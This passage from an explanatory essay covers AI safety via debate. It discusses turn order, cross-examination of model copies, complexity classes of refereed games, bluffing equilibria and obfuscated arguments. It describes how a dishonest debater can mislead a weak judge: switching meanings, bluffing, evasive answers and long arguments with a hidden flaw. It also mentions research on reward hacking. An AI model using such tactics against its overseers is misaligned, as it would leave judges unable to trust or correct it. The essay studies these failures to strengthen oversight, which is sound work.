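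The team was also concerned that speaking first or last could give a debater an advantage, and that attack and defence could be unbalanced, a familiar problem in Policy Debate, a competitive format. It therefore decided that both debaters should move simultaneously, make a constructive argument, and be able to attack the other's argument.

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. The argument, including the point it supports, must fit into 250 characters.
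2. Both read the other's argument and then write objections at the same time, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose it, so as to test the rules under unfavourable conditions.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a preset number of rounds, the judge decides the whole debate on the last round.

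These rules hide much less than a fully blind exchange, because they conceal only the opponent's current move and reveal it straight afterwards. The debaters write their arguments without seeing each other's, so neither can set the framework first. But each objection responds to an argument the objector has read, so it cannot miss its target as an attack can in the interview example.

The evidence from these debates is qualitative and doesn't isolate the effect of simultaneous moves. The team also made the debate narrow from round to round, and later let debaters question earlier copies of each other, because the dishonest debater was exploiting ambiguous wording. Barnes and colleagues called the combined rules the most promising they had, but they still had not solved the problem of arguments too large for either debater to check.

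### Experiments with language models

The order of statements can affect a debate between language models in two ways. The second speaker can respond to what the first has just said, and the judge, who reads the transcript from top to bottom, may favour whatever comes first or last. Simultaneous writing removes the first effect, but the second may remain because one statement must still come first on the page.

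*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating speeches. The simultaneous openings were meant to stop the first debater from framing the question, and to make a dishonest debater invent a convincing story without the honest argument as a reference point. The alternating speeches were meant to keep the debate on a single thread that the judge could follow. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used simultaneous turns throughout and showed the judge each debate in both arrangements, with the debaters' places swapped.

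Simultaneous turns have the practical advantage that neither statement in a round answers the other, so an experimenter can swap their order and see whether the verdict changes. In an alternating debate, the same swap would make the judge read a reply before the statement it answers.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared simultaneous and sequential turns in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Their main debates had three rounds of simultaneous turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and the same or a weaker model as judge. In a side experiment with sequential turns, the second debater also saw the first one's statement from the current round. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and the researchers concluded that any asymmetry between the debaters was unimportant.

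However, accuracy is a poor measure of the asymmetry. If the correct answer comes first in about half the debates, as it did under the study's random assignment, an advantage for the second speaker helps the honest debater in one half and hurts it in the other, so average accuracy may not change. In the interview example, average accuracy would be the same for both styles, even though speaking order doubles the honest debater's chance of winning.

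*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured how often debaters won from each speaking position. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in every pairing, with three turns each and a weaker model as judge. In all but one pairing, the second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 sequential debates. The paper attributes this to the second debater's extra chance to attack and to a last word that the first could not rebut.

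The design of the study may have inflated this effect. Before each sequential debate, one model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose opinions clashed with its own, and the models often changed sides to suit that judge. The real judge had no such opinions. If the model that chose also spoke first, the second debater would often have been left with the side that the models, and probably the judge, found more natural. On a given question, the judge picked the same side in about 86% of the sequential debates, so its own leanings clearly mattered. The questions also had no correct answers, so the result concerns persuasion rather than whether the truth wins.

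The judge in that study was a language model, and people may react to order differently. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one alternating debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit one of four known biases, which moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. One of these biases was anchoring, the pull of whatever a person hears first, but its effect alone was not statistically significant. The study cannot isolate the effect of speaking order, because it used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so an advantage for one position would be hard to tell from a difference between the stories.

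Research on discussions that are not judged contests suggests that early statements can also be influential. *When Order Matters* (2026) points out that changing the speaking order changes the conversation itself, because later speakers respond to what came before. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models with different political roles debated in all six possible orders. The order significantly shifted the models' expressed attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds, and had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. If the same holds for debates before a judge, the advantage of framing the debate first would fade as it went on, but the advantage of having the last word would remain.

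Researchers still use both formats. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose simultaneous turns to avoid favouring the second speaker, and also swapped the order of the arguments. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. This shows that simultaneous debates can inform people, but the study did not compare them with sequential debates.

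Debate training has worked when one debater can see the other's turn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. One copy wrote a solution, and another read it and wrote a critique. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, against 73% for training without a critic, and held up better as training continued. Matches between earlier and later versions of the debaters showed no clear sign of cycling.

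The critic spoke last in this format, and in preliminary runs it won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers responded by limiting critiques to 150 words rather than making the turns simultaneous, which would make little sense when one side's job is to criticise the other's solution. When they weakened the judge, letting the first debater reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable, although preliminary runs with the stronger judge had shown no such benefit.

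## The case for private questions and messages

Private questions hide more than simultaneous statements, which hide a debater's current move only until both sides have written. The judge or the opponent puts a question to one debater, and whoever answers does not know what else has happened in the debate. A liar therefore has to settle on one story beforehand and cannot adjust it to each new challenge. An honest debater loses little, because the truth is the same whatever anyone has said. In theory, private questions can also let a weak judge settle harder problems than an open debate would.

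### A claim that changes its meaning

Barnes and colleagues ran into ambiguity after they changed their human debates so that each narrowed to one small claim. In one of their examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that two of the five are "between 5 and 10", which leaves three between 0 and 5.

Where the mistake lies depends on what "between" means. If the upper range leaves out 5, it contains only one prime, and the count of two is false. If it includes 5, the count is true, but both ranges contain 5, so the two counts do not add up to the number of primes up to 10. The honest debater has to attack either the count or the addition. If the judge follows the logic without error, the honest debater wins when its attack matches the opponent's meaning and loses otherwise.

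| Honest debater's chance of winning | Upper range leaves out 5 | Upper range includes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the count | 1 | 0 |
| Attack the addition | 0 | 1 |

This is matching pennies again. An opponent that chooses its meaning after hearing the attack always wins. If it has to choose first, it always loses, and if both sides choose at once, each wins half the time.

In a case this small, the honest debater could ask what "between" means before attacking. That was harder in the team's physics debates. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and air together, its displacement does not change. The debater used whichever meaning protected the step under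 attack. The honest debater had very little space and could not reliably expose the switch. The judge could not simply rule against ambiguity, since an honest debater with so little space is ambiguous too.

Barnes and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as questions get larger. They consider a computation that runs for 2^n steps with a memory too large to write into the transcript. The dishonest debater gives a false result and briefly describes the memory's state at the halfway point. Two moves later, the debate is about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end all have vague descriptions. Exponentially many exact middle states may fit the beginning, and exponentially many may fit the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater cannot find the faulty half with a polynomial number of ordinary questions.

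### Questioning a copy

The team's remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier version of its opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same term for a debater picking out a faulty gate.

1. A debater picks one of its opponent's earlier statements and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The organisers make a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that statement. For a language model, they could run the same model on the transcript up to that point.
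3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without having seen the later debate.
4. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The chosen question and answer enter the transcript in place of an argument.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore attacks the count, since 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. The opponent always loses when it has to commit to a meaning before the attack, as it does here.

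The question goes to an early copy because a debater that has seen the later rounds may be able to work out which answer would save its argument. If a dishonest debater lets its copies answer inconsistently, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers. A copy can also refuse to answer. In the iceberg debate, it might insist that "displacement" refers neither to the ice alone nor to the ice and air. The honest debater can rephrase the question and, if the refusals continue, quote them as evidence of evasion. If a copy will not say whether it accepts a claim, its debater should not be able to rely on that claim later. Barnes and colleagues accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the method. Their evidence that it helps in practice consists of worked examples.

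Cross-examination also deals with the long computation, assuming the debaters are copies of one model and each knows how the other would answer. Suppose that the opponent's copies, if asked at the start for any given bit of the memory at any given step, would usually give the same answer. Together, these answers describe a complete run of the computation that nobody has written down. The run starts correctly and ends with a false result, so it contains a faulty step. In each round, the honest debater can work out which half of the remaining run contains that step and choose it, until the dispute is about a single step involving only a few bits. If the opponent keeps to its usual answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit to make the step look correct, the honest debater asks an early copy for that bit several times and will very probably get an answer that contradicts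 the change.

### A player that forgets

A debater and its copies win or lose together, so a game theorist can treat them as one player that moves in several places. When a copy answers, this player may already have made statements in later rounds that the copy doesn't know about. The copy's information set then contains positions with different records of the player's own earlier moves, so the player has imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a team with limited communication as a single "meta-player" that forgets. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the idea to highly distributed agents, which act in one place without the information they had in another.

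A player who is asked the same question ten times in one debate, and cannot tell the first time from the tenth, passes through a single information set ten times. Tewolde and colleagues call this kind of forgetting absentmindedness and note that the best strategy may have to be random.

Private messages alone do not cause imperfect recall. If the judge questions a debater in private and the debater remembers every question and answer, the game has imperfect information but perfect recall. How hard a problem the judge can settle depends on whether the game has perfect or imperfect recall.

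### What the judge can settle

Theorists study these differences in refereed games. Two debaters with unlimited computing power argue for "yes" and "no", and a judge that runs in polynomial time exchanges messages with each of them. Neither debater sees the other's messages with the judge unless the judge passes them on, and the judge may toss coins in secret. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys two definitions of success. In the exact version, the answer is yes if the "yes" side can win with probability at least 1/2. In the approximate version, the side with the right answer must be able to win with probability at least 2/3. The approximate version is more relevant to AI debate, because training could not detect a tiny advantage.

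**Visible moves give PSPACE.** If the judge relays every message, the game is an open debate like that of Irving and colleagues. Such a debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, a result that goes back to Chandra and Stockmeyer. It cannot decide anything harder, because a program can solve the game by searching its tree one line at a time, which takes little more memory than storing a single transcript. Feigenbaum notes that the class remains PSPACE under many changes to the rules, such as replacing one debater with a player that moves at random.

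Private messages with perfect recall give EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the length of the question. EXP includes PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it repeats one.

When messages are private, a game can't be solved by searching one line of play at a time, because a debater must act the same way at every position in an information set, and those positions lie on different lines. But Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that solves games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The tree of a refereed game is exponentially large, so exponential time is enough to solve it. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits the converse, that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP, to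 Feige and Kilian, who proved it in 1997 by arithmetization. This technique turns a computation into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a judge that tests a random point will probably detect a false claim.

Feige and Kilian needed a polynomial number of rounds for this result. They showed that a judge who privately asks each debater one question and receives one private reply from each can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the same problems a judge can decide with a long visible debate.

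**If only one side has imperfect recall, a judge can decide NEXP or coNEXP.** A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so no debater could write it into a transcript. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, showed that a judge can settle exactly these problems if the "yes" side has imperfect recall and the "no" side does not. If only the "no" side has imperfect recall, the class is coNEXP, in which the "no" answers have such proofs.

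A forgetful debater is useful because it behaves like a printed copy of the proof. The judge can ask for any line, and the debater has to answer without knowing which other lines the judge has asked for, so it can't adapt its answers to hide a contradiction. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, remark that imperfect recall essentially turns the debaters into oracles, which answer each question independently. They point to a similar result for provers that cooperate to convince the judge but cannot talk to each other during questioning. The judge can again decide any problem in NEXP, with only two provers and one round.

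The class is contained in NEXP because a machine can guess the forgetful side's strategy and check it. A random strategy matters only through its effect on the probability of each ending, and a mixture of at most about as many fixed plans as there are endings can reproduce that effect. The machine therefore needs to guess only an exponentially long description. It can then work out the other side's best reply in exponential time because that side has perfect recall.

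Chen and colleagues credit Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor with showing that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP^NP if both sides have imperfect recall, meaning that they can forget earlier parts of the game. EXP^NP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time with an NP oracle, which instantly answers any question in NP, including exponentially long ones. Feigenbaum calls the known limits on refereed games with imperfect recall "almost tight".

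| Debaters' information and memory | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| All moves visible | PSPACE |
| Private messages, perfect recall, one round | PSPACE |
| Private messages, perfect recall, many rounds | EXP |
| Only the "yes" side forgets | NEXP |
| Only the "no" side forgets | coNEXP |
| Both sides forget | at least EXP^NP |

Theorists widely believe that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are different classes, but nobody has proved it.

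### Why cross-examination gives NEXP and not more

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Their rules let each debater question copies of the other, so both sides have imperfect recall. The last row of the table might therefore suggest a class larger than NEXP.

The difference between NEXP and EXP^NP comes from how many sides may need to hold a long proof. In a NEXP problem, only the "yes" side needs one. In an EXP^NP problem, the debaters may disagree about any of the oracle's many answers, and whoever claims that an answer is "yes" needs its proof. That could be either debater, so the judge must be able to use both debaters as printed proofs. The guess-and-check method also fails when both sides are forgetful. The machine can still guess one side's strategy, but finding the other side's best reply is now hard as well. Koller and Megiddo proved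 that deciding whether one forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even measured against the size of the game tree, and that the problem is harder still when both players forget.

NEXP is therefore best read as a minimum for cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues argue that debate can solve problems in this class, but their argument doesn't rule out harder ones. The theorem about two forgetful sides doesn't settle whether debate can solve those, because its players have an ability that copies of an AI system lack. Each player in the theorem picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout, even when it has forgotten everything else. This lets a forgetful player coordinate with itself in ways its opponent cannot predict. In cross-examination both debaters are copies of the same model, and Barnes and colleagues assume that a debater and its copies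 cannot coordinate without the other side knowing.

Another route to NEXP is through team games, where several players on one side each see only part of the game. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, place such games in NEXP if the number of moves is bounded, and note that no algorithm can solve them in general if it is not. To find out whether a team can force a win in a bounded game, a machine again guesses the team's plan and checks it against every sequence of moves by the other side. The opponents' memory does not matter, since a forced win must work against all their moves. Cross-examination rarely gives the honest debater a forced win of this kind, because the debater may have to repeat a question before a contradiction appears.

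### Games with no equilibrium

Without a shared secret, there may be no stable way to play. Barnes and colleagues believe that cross-examination has no equilibria in general, and they illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where a team loses if its members make different moves. All four players are copies of each other, so teammates cannot agree on a move without the other team knowing it.

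If the teammates could share a secret, they could use it to pick one of the three moves at random and both play it, and no opponent could do better than break even on average. Without a secret, they have to randomise separately. If each picks a move with equal probability, their moves differ two times in three, and they lose. An opposing team that always plays rock then wins 7/9 of the games, draws 1/9 and loses 1/9.

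No other mixture solves the problem. Let m be the probability that the teammates differ, and suppose the opposing team always plays the same move. Its average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, is m plus or minus terms for the cases in which the teammates agree. Those terms cancel when the results for rock, paper and scissors are added, leaving 3m. If m is above zero, at least one of the three moves beats the team on average. If m is zero, the team always plays the same move, and the opponent can play the one that beats it. Each team can therefore do better than break even once it knows how the other plays. Neither team could do so in an equilibrium of a game that treats both alike, so no equilibrium exists.

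Cross-examination creates the same tension. A debater gains from being unpredictable to its opponent, but its copies have to give matching answers. This is less of a problem for an honest debater, because its copies can agree by telling the truth. But even an honest debater may need to randomise between true arguments, as in the interview example with simultaneous statements. If the opponent could ask a copy of the debater from before its opening statement which argument it was going to make, the copy would choose afresh and might name a different one. The rules prevent this by requiring each question to refer to something already written and using a copy from just after it was written.

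Training makes the problem worse because the debaters may have no stable strategy to settle on, and even a good strategy against a fixed opponent may be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues note that for a single forgetful player, it is NP-complete to tell whether some strategy reaches a target payoff or every strategy falls short of it by a fixed margin.

### Honest mistakes

Cross-examination treats contradictory answers as evidence of dishonesty, but honest debaters contradict themselves too. The danger is greater if the questioner can ask repeatedly and show the judge only one answer. If an honest debater's copies misread a question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A dishonest debater whose copies choose between two meanings at random will contradict itself in ten attempts about 99.8% of the time. But a judge who sees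 only one answer cannot tell one mistake in ten from random answers. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, though the judge would have more to read.

The risk is greatest with obscure questions. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest copies would probably disagree. A judge who punished every mismatch would then reward the debater for asking it.

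### Hints between teammates

Human debaters cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for copying. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can take the debate back to that point. The opponent then confirms the answer, and the debate resumes. This requires debaters to act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

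The second substitute uses teams of two, A with partner A* and B with partner B*. The partners leave the room while A and B debate, and the debaters may write notes for each other that the judge does not see. If A suspects that B has changed a meaning, the team can challenge:

1. B* reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed statement, and answers A's question.
2. A* reads the whole debate and sees both answers, one from B and one from B*, without being told which is which.
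3. If A* correctly picks out the answer from B*, team A wins.

The idea is that an answer shaped by the later debate should look different from one that is not. The researchers had not tested this version, and commenters found several weaknesses in it. If the two answers are the same, A* can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. A team that expects to lose the debate would therefore gain by challenging, whether or not its opponent had cheated. A challenge also brings A* up to date, so A could use it to pass on information and get a second opinion. If the rules allow only one challenge in the whole debate, a dishonest team might use it early to stop the honest team from challenging.

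### Yes-or-no questions with flipped wording

One commenter proposed removing A* and asking yes-or-no questions. B answers, B* answers from the notes up to the disputed point, and team A wins outright if the answers differ. Without A*, no player has to guess or can receive hints. But B and B* could agree beforehand to answer "yes" to everything, so they would never contradict each other.

Another commenter suggested reversing the wording of one question at random. One teammate might be asked whether B thinks an animal is a dog, and the other whether B thinks it is not a dog. Consistent teammates would give opposite answers, so a pair that always said "yes" would be exposed as inconsistent. A could also use the answers directly, by wording its question so that a "yes" helped its argument. The method fails if the teammates can tell which wording is reversed, and it works only for questions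 that are easy to reverse.

Yes-or-no answers also reveal less than free answers. If B says "dog" and B* says "canine", a sensible reader can judge whether the difference matters, which is not possible by strictly comparing the words. Free answers are better at catching a player who has no fixed meaning in mind. In a game where one player thinks of a word and the other narrows it down with questions, the first player can cheat by switching to another word that fits every answer so far. If B* must name the word from B's notes, B has to write one down in advance and keep to it. A yes-or-no question, even one asking whether the notes contain a word, is easier to evade, because B can use the notes to tell B* to answer yes when they contain no word.

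## The case that debaters always hide something from each other

Designers choose to hide information when they use simultaneous statements or private questions. On the third view, something stays hidden even when the designer leaves everything open, because a debater that has read the whole transcript may still lack something it needs for its next move. Irving and colleagues noted in a 2018 footnote that a debater of limited capacity can make a perfect-information game act like an imperfect-information one.

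Reading the transcript may not be enough, either because one debater knows a fact that the other does not, such as how reliable a piece of evidence is, or because the consequences of the statements are too hard for either debater to work out. Unlimited thinking time would solve only the second problem.

### Bluffing in an open debate

Suppose Alice has a piece of evidence for her answer. It is good with probability 1/2, and only she knows whether it is. She can claim that it is good or make no claim. If she makes no claim, the judge decides based on the rest of the debate, and she wins with probability 0.3. If she makes the claim, Bob can concede the point, which gives her a 0.8 chance of winning, or challenge it. If he challenges it, the judge examines the evidence, and Alice wins if it is good and loses if it is bad.

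The debaters take turns, and each hears everything the other says. The game still has imperfect information, because the quality of the evidence is a chance move that Bob does not see. When Alice makes her claim, Bob cannot tell whether he is at the position with good evidence or the one with bad evidence, so the two form a single information set.

When her evidence is good, Alice should always make the claim, because she then wins with probability at least 0.8. When it is bad, she can keep quiet or bluff. The table shows her chance of winning, averaged over good and bad evidence.

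| Alice's plan | Bob always concedes | Bob always challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only when the evidence is good | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Always claim | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium, so both debaters have to randomise. Let b be the probability that Alice makes the claim when her evidence is bad. A fraction 1/(1 + b) of her claims are then true, so she wins with that probability if Bob challenges. If he concedes, she wins with probability 0.8. Bob is indifferent between challenging and conceding when these are equal, at b = 0.25. Let c be the probability that Bob challenges. When Alice's evidence is bad, bluffing wins with probability 0.8(1 − c) and keeping quiet wins with probability 0.3, so she is indifferent when c = 0.625.

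At this equilibrium, Alice bluffs in 25% of the debates in which her evidence is bad, and Bob challenges 62.5% of her claims. When her evidence is bad, she wins 30% of the time, the same as if she had kept quiet. When it is good, she wins with probability 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.925. Her overall probability of winning is 0.6125. If Bob could see the evidence, he would concede every true claim and challenge every false one, so Alice would never bluff and her overall probability of winning would be 0.55.

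Alice therefore gains 0.0625 from her private knowledge, all of it in debates where she tells the truth. Because she might be bluffing, Bob wastes challenges on good evidence. If she never bluffed, Bob could learn to concede every claim, and she would fall back to 0.55. Training that rewards only winning would thus push an honest Alice towards some bluffing. Bob can refute any lie with certainty in this game, but he can't tell which claims are lies, so one claim in five is false.

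Irving and colleagues built a game for human players that shows what changes when both debaters know the facts. Two players, Alice and Bob, see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge does not see. They argue freely, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so leaving his pixel unused amounts to admitting that she is right. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. But leaving the pixel unused is an admission only because Bob has seen the picture. Otherwise, revealing a pixel would be a gamble, like the challenge in the bluffing example.

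### When evidence that nobody can fake is enough

Economists studied this situation long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them, because their reports can be verified.

If Alice can show the judge her evidence without waiting for a challenge, she will do so whenever it is good, and win. A sceptical judge will then take silence as a sign that the evidence is bad and rule against her, so the verdict matches the evidence in every debate. Economists call this the unravelling argument. It depends on the judge drawing the right conclusion from silence. If Alice still had her 0.3 chance of winning when she stayed silent, she would win three in ten of the debates in which her evidence was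 bad.

Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision maker who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the issue and the parties' interests, may not need competing parties. For a decision maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for that knowledge and sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a simpler condition for full disclosure: in every state of the world, some party must want that state known.

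A zero-sum debate meets this condition if both debaters know the facts and can prove them, because any fact that hurts one helps the other. The bluffing example does not meet it, because Bob would want the judge to know that the evidence is bad but doesn't know it himself, and Alice has an incentive to hide it.

Scepticism can't always make up for this. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know. The unravelling argument then fails, because a silent party may have nothing to report. Suppose that Alice has examined her evidence in only 60% of debates and that nobody can check whether she has. She shows it whenever she knows it to be good, which happens in 30% of debates. She is silent in the other 70%, and a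 judge who always took silence to mean bad evidence would be wrong in two-sevenths of those debates. Some equilibria of Shin's model still give the arbitrator a simple rule, which depends only on the probabilities of the underlying facts.

A debater can also mislead by choosing which facts to present. In *Strategic Argumentation*, the economist Wioletta Dziuda studies a single expert who may be biased. The decision maker can verify each argument but not how many arguments exist. In every equilibrium, the biased expert exaggerates the case for the favoured side but does not hide all the unfavourable arguments. An opponent could supply the missing arguments only if they knew them, and would otherwise be no better placed than the decision maker.

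So evidence that nobody can fake lets the judge reach the truth if, for every damaging fact, some debater knows it, can show it and gains by showing it. Otherwise, the judge has to know what each debater could have shown. Evidence that never appears doesn't help in either case. Irving and colleagues remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed.

Most debate experiments with texts are designed to meet the easier condition. Both debaters read a story the judge has not seen and can show the judge certified quotes from it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes human experiments of this type, for which his team hired half of New York University's debate team. The judges did significantly better with debates than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. He contrasts this with Google DeepMind's tests on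 closed-book questions, which had no text to quote and gave no positive results for debate. That pattern fits the economic theory, but another explanation is that a judge who hasn't read the story learns something from almost any genuine quote.

### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An honest debater can lose because its computation is limited, even if its opponent has no private evidence. In a 2020 follow-up to their human debates, Barnes and colleagues reported that a dishonest debater could often make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

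One argument that debaters can always hide something uses elementary logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a claim F, which both debaters know to be false. She picks a statement A that neither can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because a true statement can't imply a false one. Bob knows all this but still has only an even chance of challenging the false claim.

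Suppose Bob challenges A. Alice picks another unsettled statement, B, and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on B. She can split the claim that A implies F in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob reaches it with probability 1/1,024. He was in the same position in the version of the prime-counting debate where he had to name a half before hearing Alice's split, but there the rules kept her statement from him, while here he has heard everything.

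The ordinary prime-counting debate has the same weakness if the debaters can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones. Suppose Alice's total is too high by eight. She estimates the count for each half and splits the excess evenly between them, so that her numbers add up. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he has to guess which half to dispute. The expected excess halves in each round, so after ten rounds it is 8/1,024 of a prime. If the estimates are fairly accurate, Alice's count for the small range that remains will usually be correct, and Bob will lose.

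Barnes came across one case by accident while playing both sides of a physics debate. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, and she had a separate argument based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, but she couldn't say which step of the Bernoulli argument failed. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such arguments for every physics question they were using.

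The judge can't solve the problem by siding with a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob says it does, citing a fast test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says it has no such factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows at least one of her claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Alice can likewise say that Bob's proof must contain a mistake she can't locate. Any step of Bob's proof that the judge checks will hold up, but if Alice split her argument into many small claims, almost all of those would too.

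If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can show a flaw, they will accept Alice's, but if they reject every argument the opponent calls flawed, they will also reject Bob's proof. In this example, Bob could point out that finding factors is far harder than checking a proof, so his failure to find a mistake is weak evidence that Alice's argument is correct. Barnes and colleagues accept that answer here but found no comparable answer in the physics debates.

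The problem greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem and the extension to NEXP through cross-examination both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues conclude that if the honest debater can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can essentially trust only answers in the class MA, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast randomized program can check. For these problems, the debaters could write out the whole proof and have it checked, without having to choose branches cleverly.

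Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treats the problem as an active research topic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a way around it for arguments that aren't too sensitive to any one step.

### Hidden information or hard computation?

Two recent definitions of an obfuscated argument differ on whether its author can know where the flaw is. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), neither debater can feasibly identify it. Li and colleagues require only that one debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the other can't efficiently refute, so their definition includes cases in which Alice knows where the flaw is. For instance, she might multiply two primes she chose to make a large number, then deny that it has any factors.

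If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the difficulty is computational, and the game has perfect information in every respect that matters to the players. The flaw's location is like a coin toss that neither can see, so it makes no difference whether the toss comes before or after Bob picks a claim to challenge. If it comes after, every player knows all earlier moves, and backward induction solves the game. In the argument with 1,024 small claims, Alice wins with probability 1,023/1,024. Bob almost always loses even though the debate is already like chess, so making it more like chess would not help him.

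*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, models both debaters as consulting the same source of shortcuts, which answers each query with yes, no or "don't know". Each shortcut stands for a longer chain of steps that a human could judge. Suppose a computation takes 1,000 shortcuts, each of which expands into 1,000 steps. If Bob can name the faulty shortcut, Alice expands only that one, and the debate covers about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Alice can choose a computation in which every shortcut returns "don't know", and make up the answers so that exactly one is wrong. The source can't help Bob find the wrong answer, so he would have to check all million steps.

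The distinction between hidden information and hard computation matters because disclosure can address the first, while the second calls for more computing power or a different argument. In a discussion of the follow-up, one contributor suggested that mild obfuscation is common in tasks such as finding the best option, where more work might turn up a better answer. The judge could then give each debater extra resources in turn and see whether the verdict changes. In the factoring case, no realistic amount of extra computing would be enough.

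A question can be too hard for the debaters even when all its information is in the open. In a debate about a simulation with random steps, the organisers can write the random seed, a number that determines every random value, into the question, so that nothing is hidden or left to chance. Irving and colleagues still doubt that practical systems could learn to play this version, especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

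*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes how a debater can use hidden information to challenge a claim that is hard to check by computation. Suppose Alice claims to know that a large number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate the same kind of question about the product. If the copy claims that there are no factors, Bob can prove it wrong by revealing the primes.

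This works only if Bob can build a problem together with its solution, and the copy can't tell it from a real one. Bob can't do this for proof-of-work puzzles, because finding even one puzzle together with its solution is hard. These puzzles are based on scrambling functions that are practically impossible to reverse. A commenter asked why the copy wouldn't just answer "I don't know". One reply was that such answers would count against Alice only if the test problems were known to be as hard as the original ones, and that nobody had found a useful way to define "as hard as".

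### Sharing weights and activations

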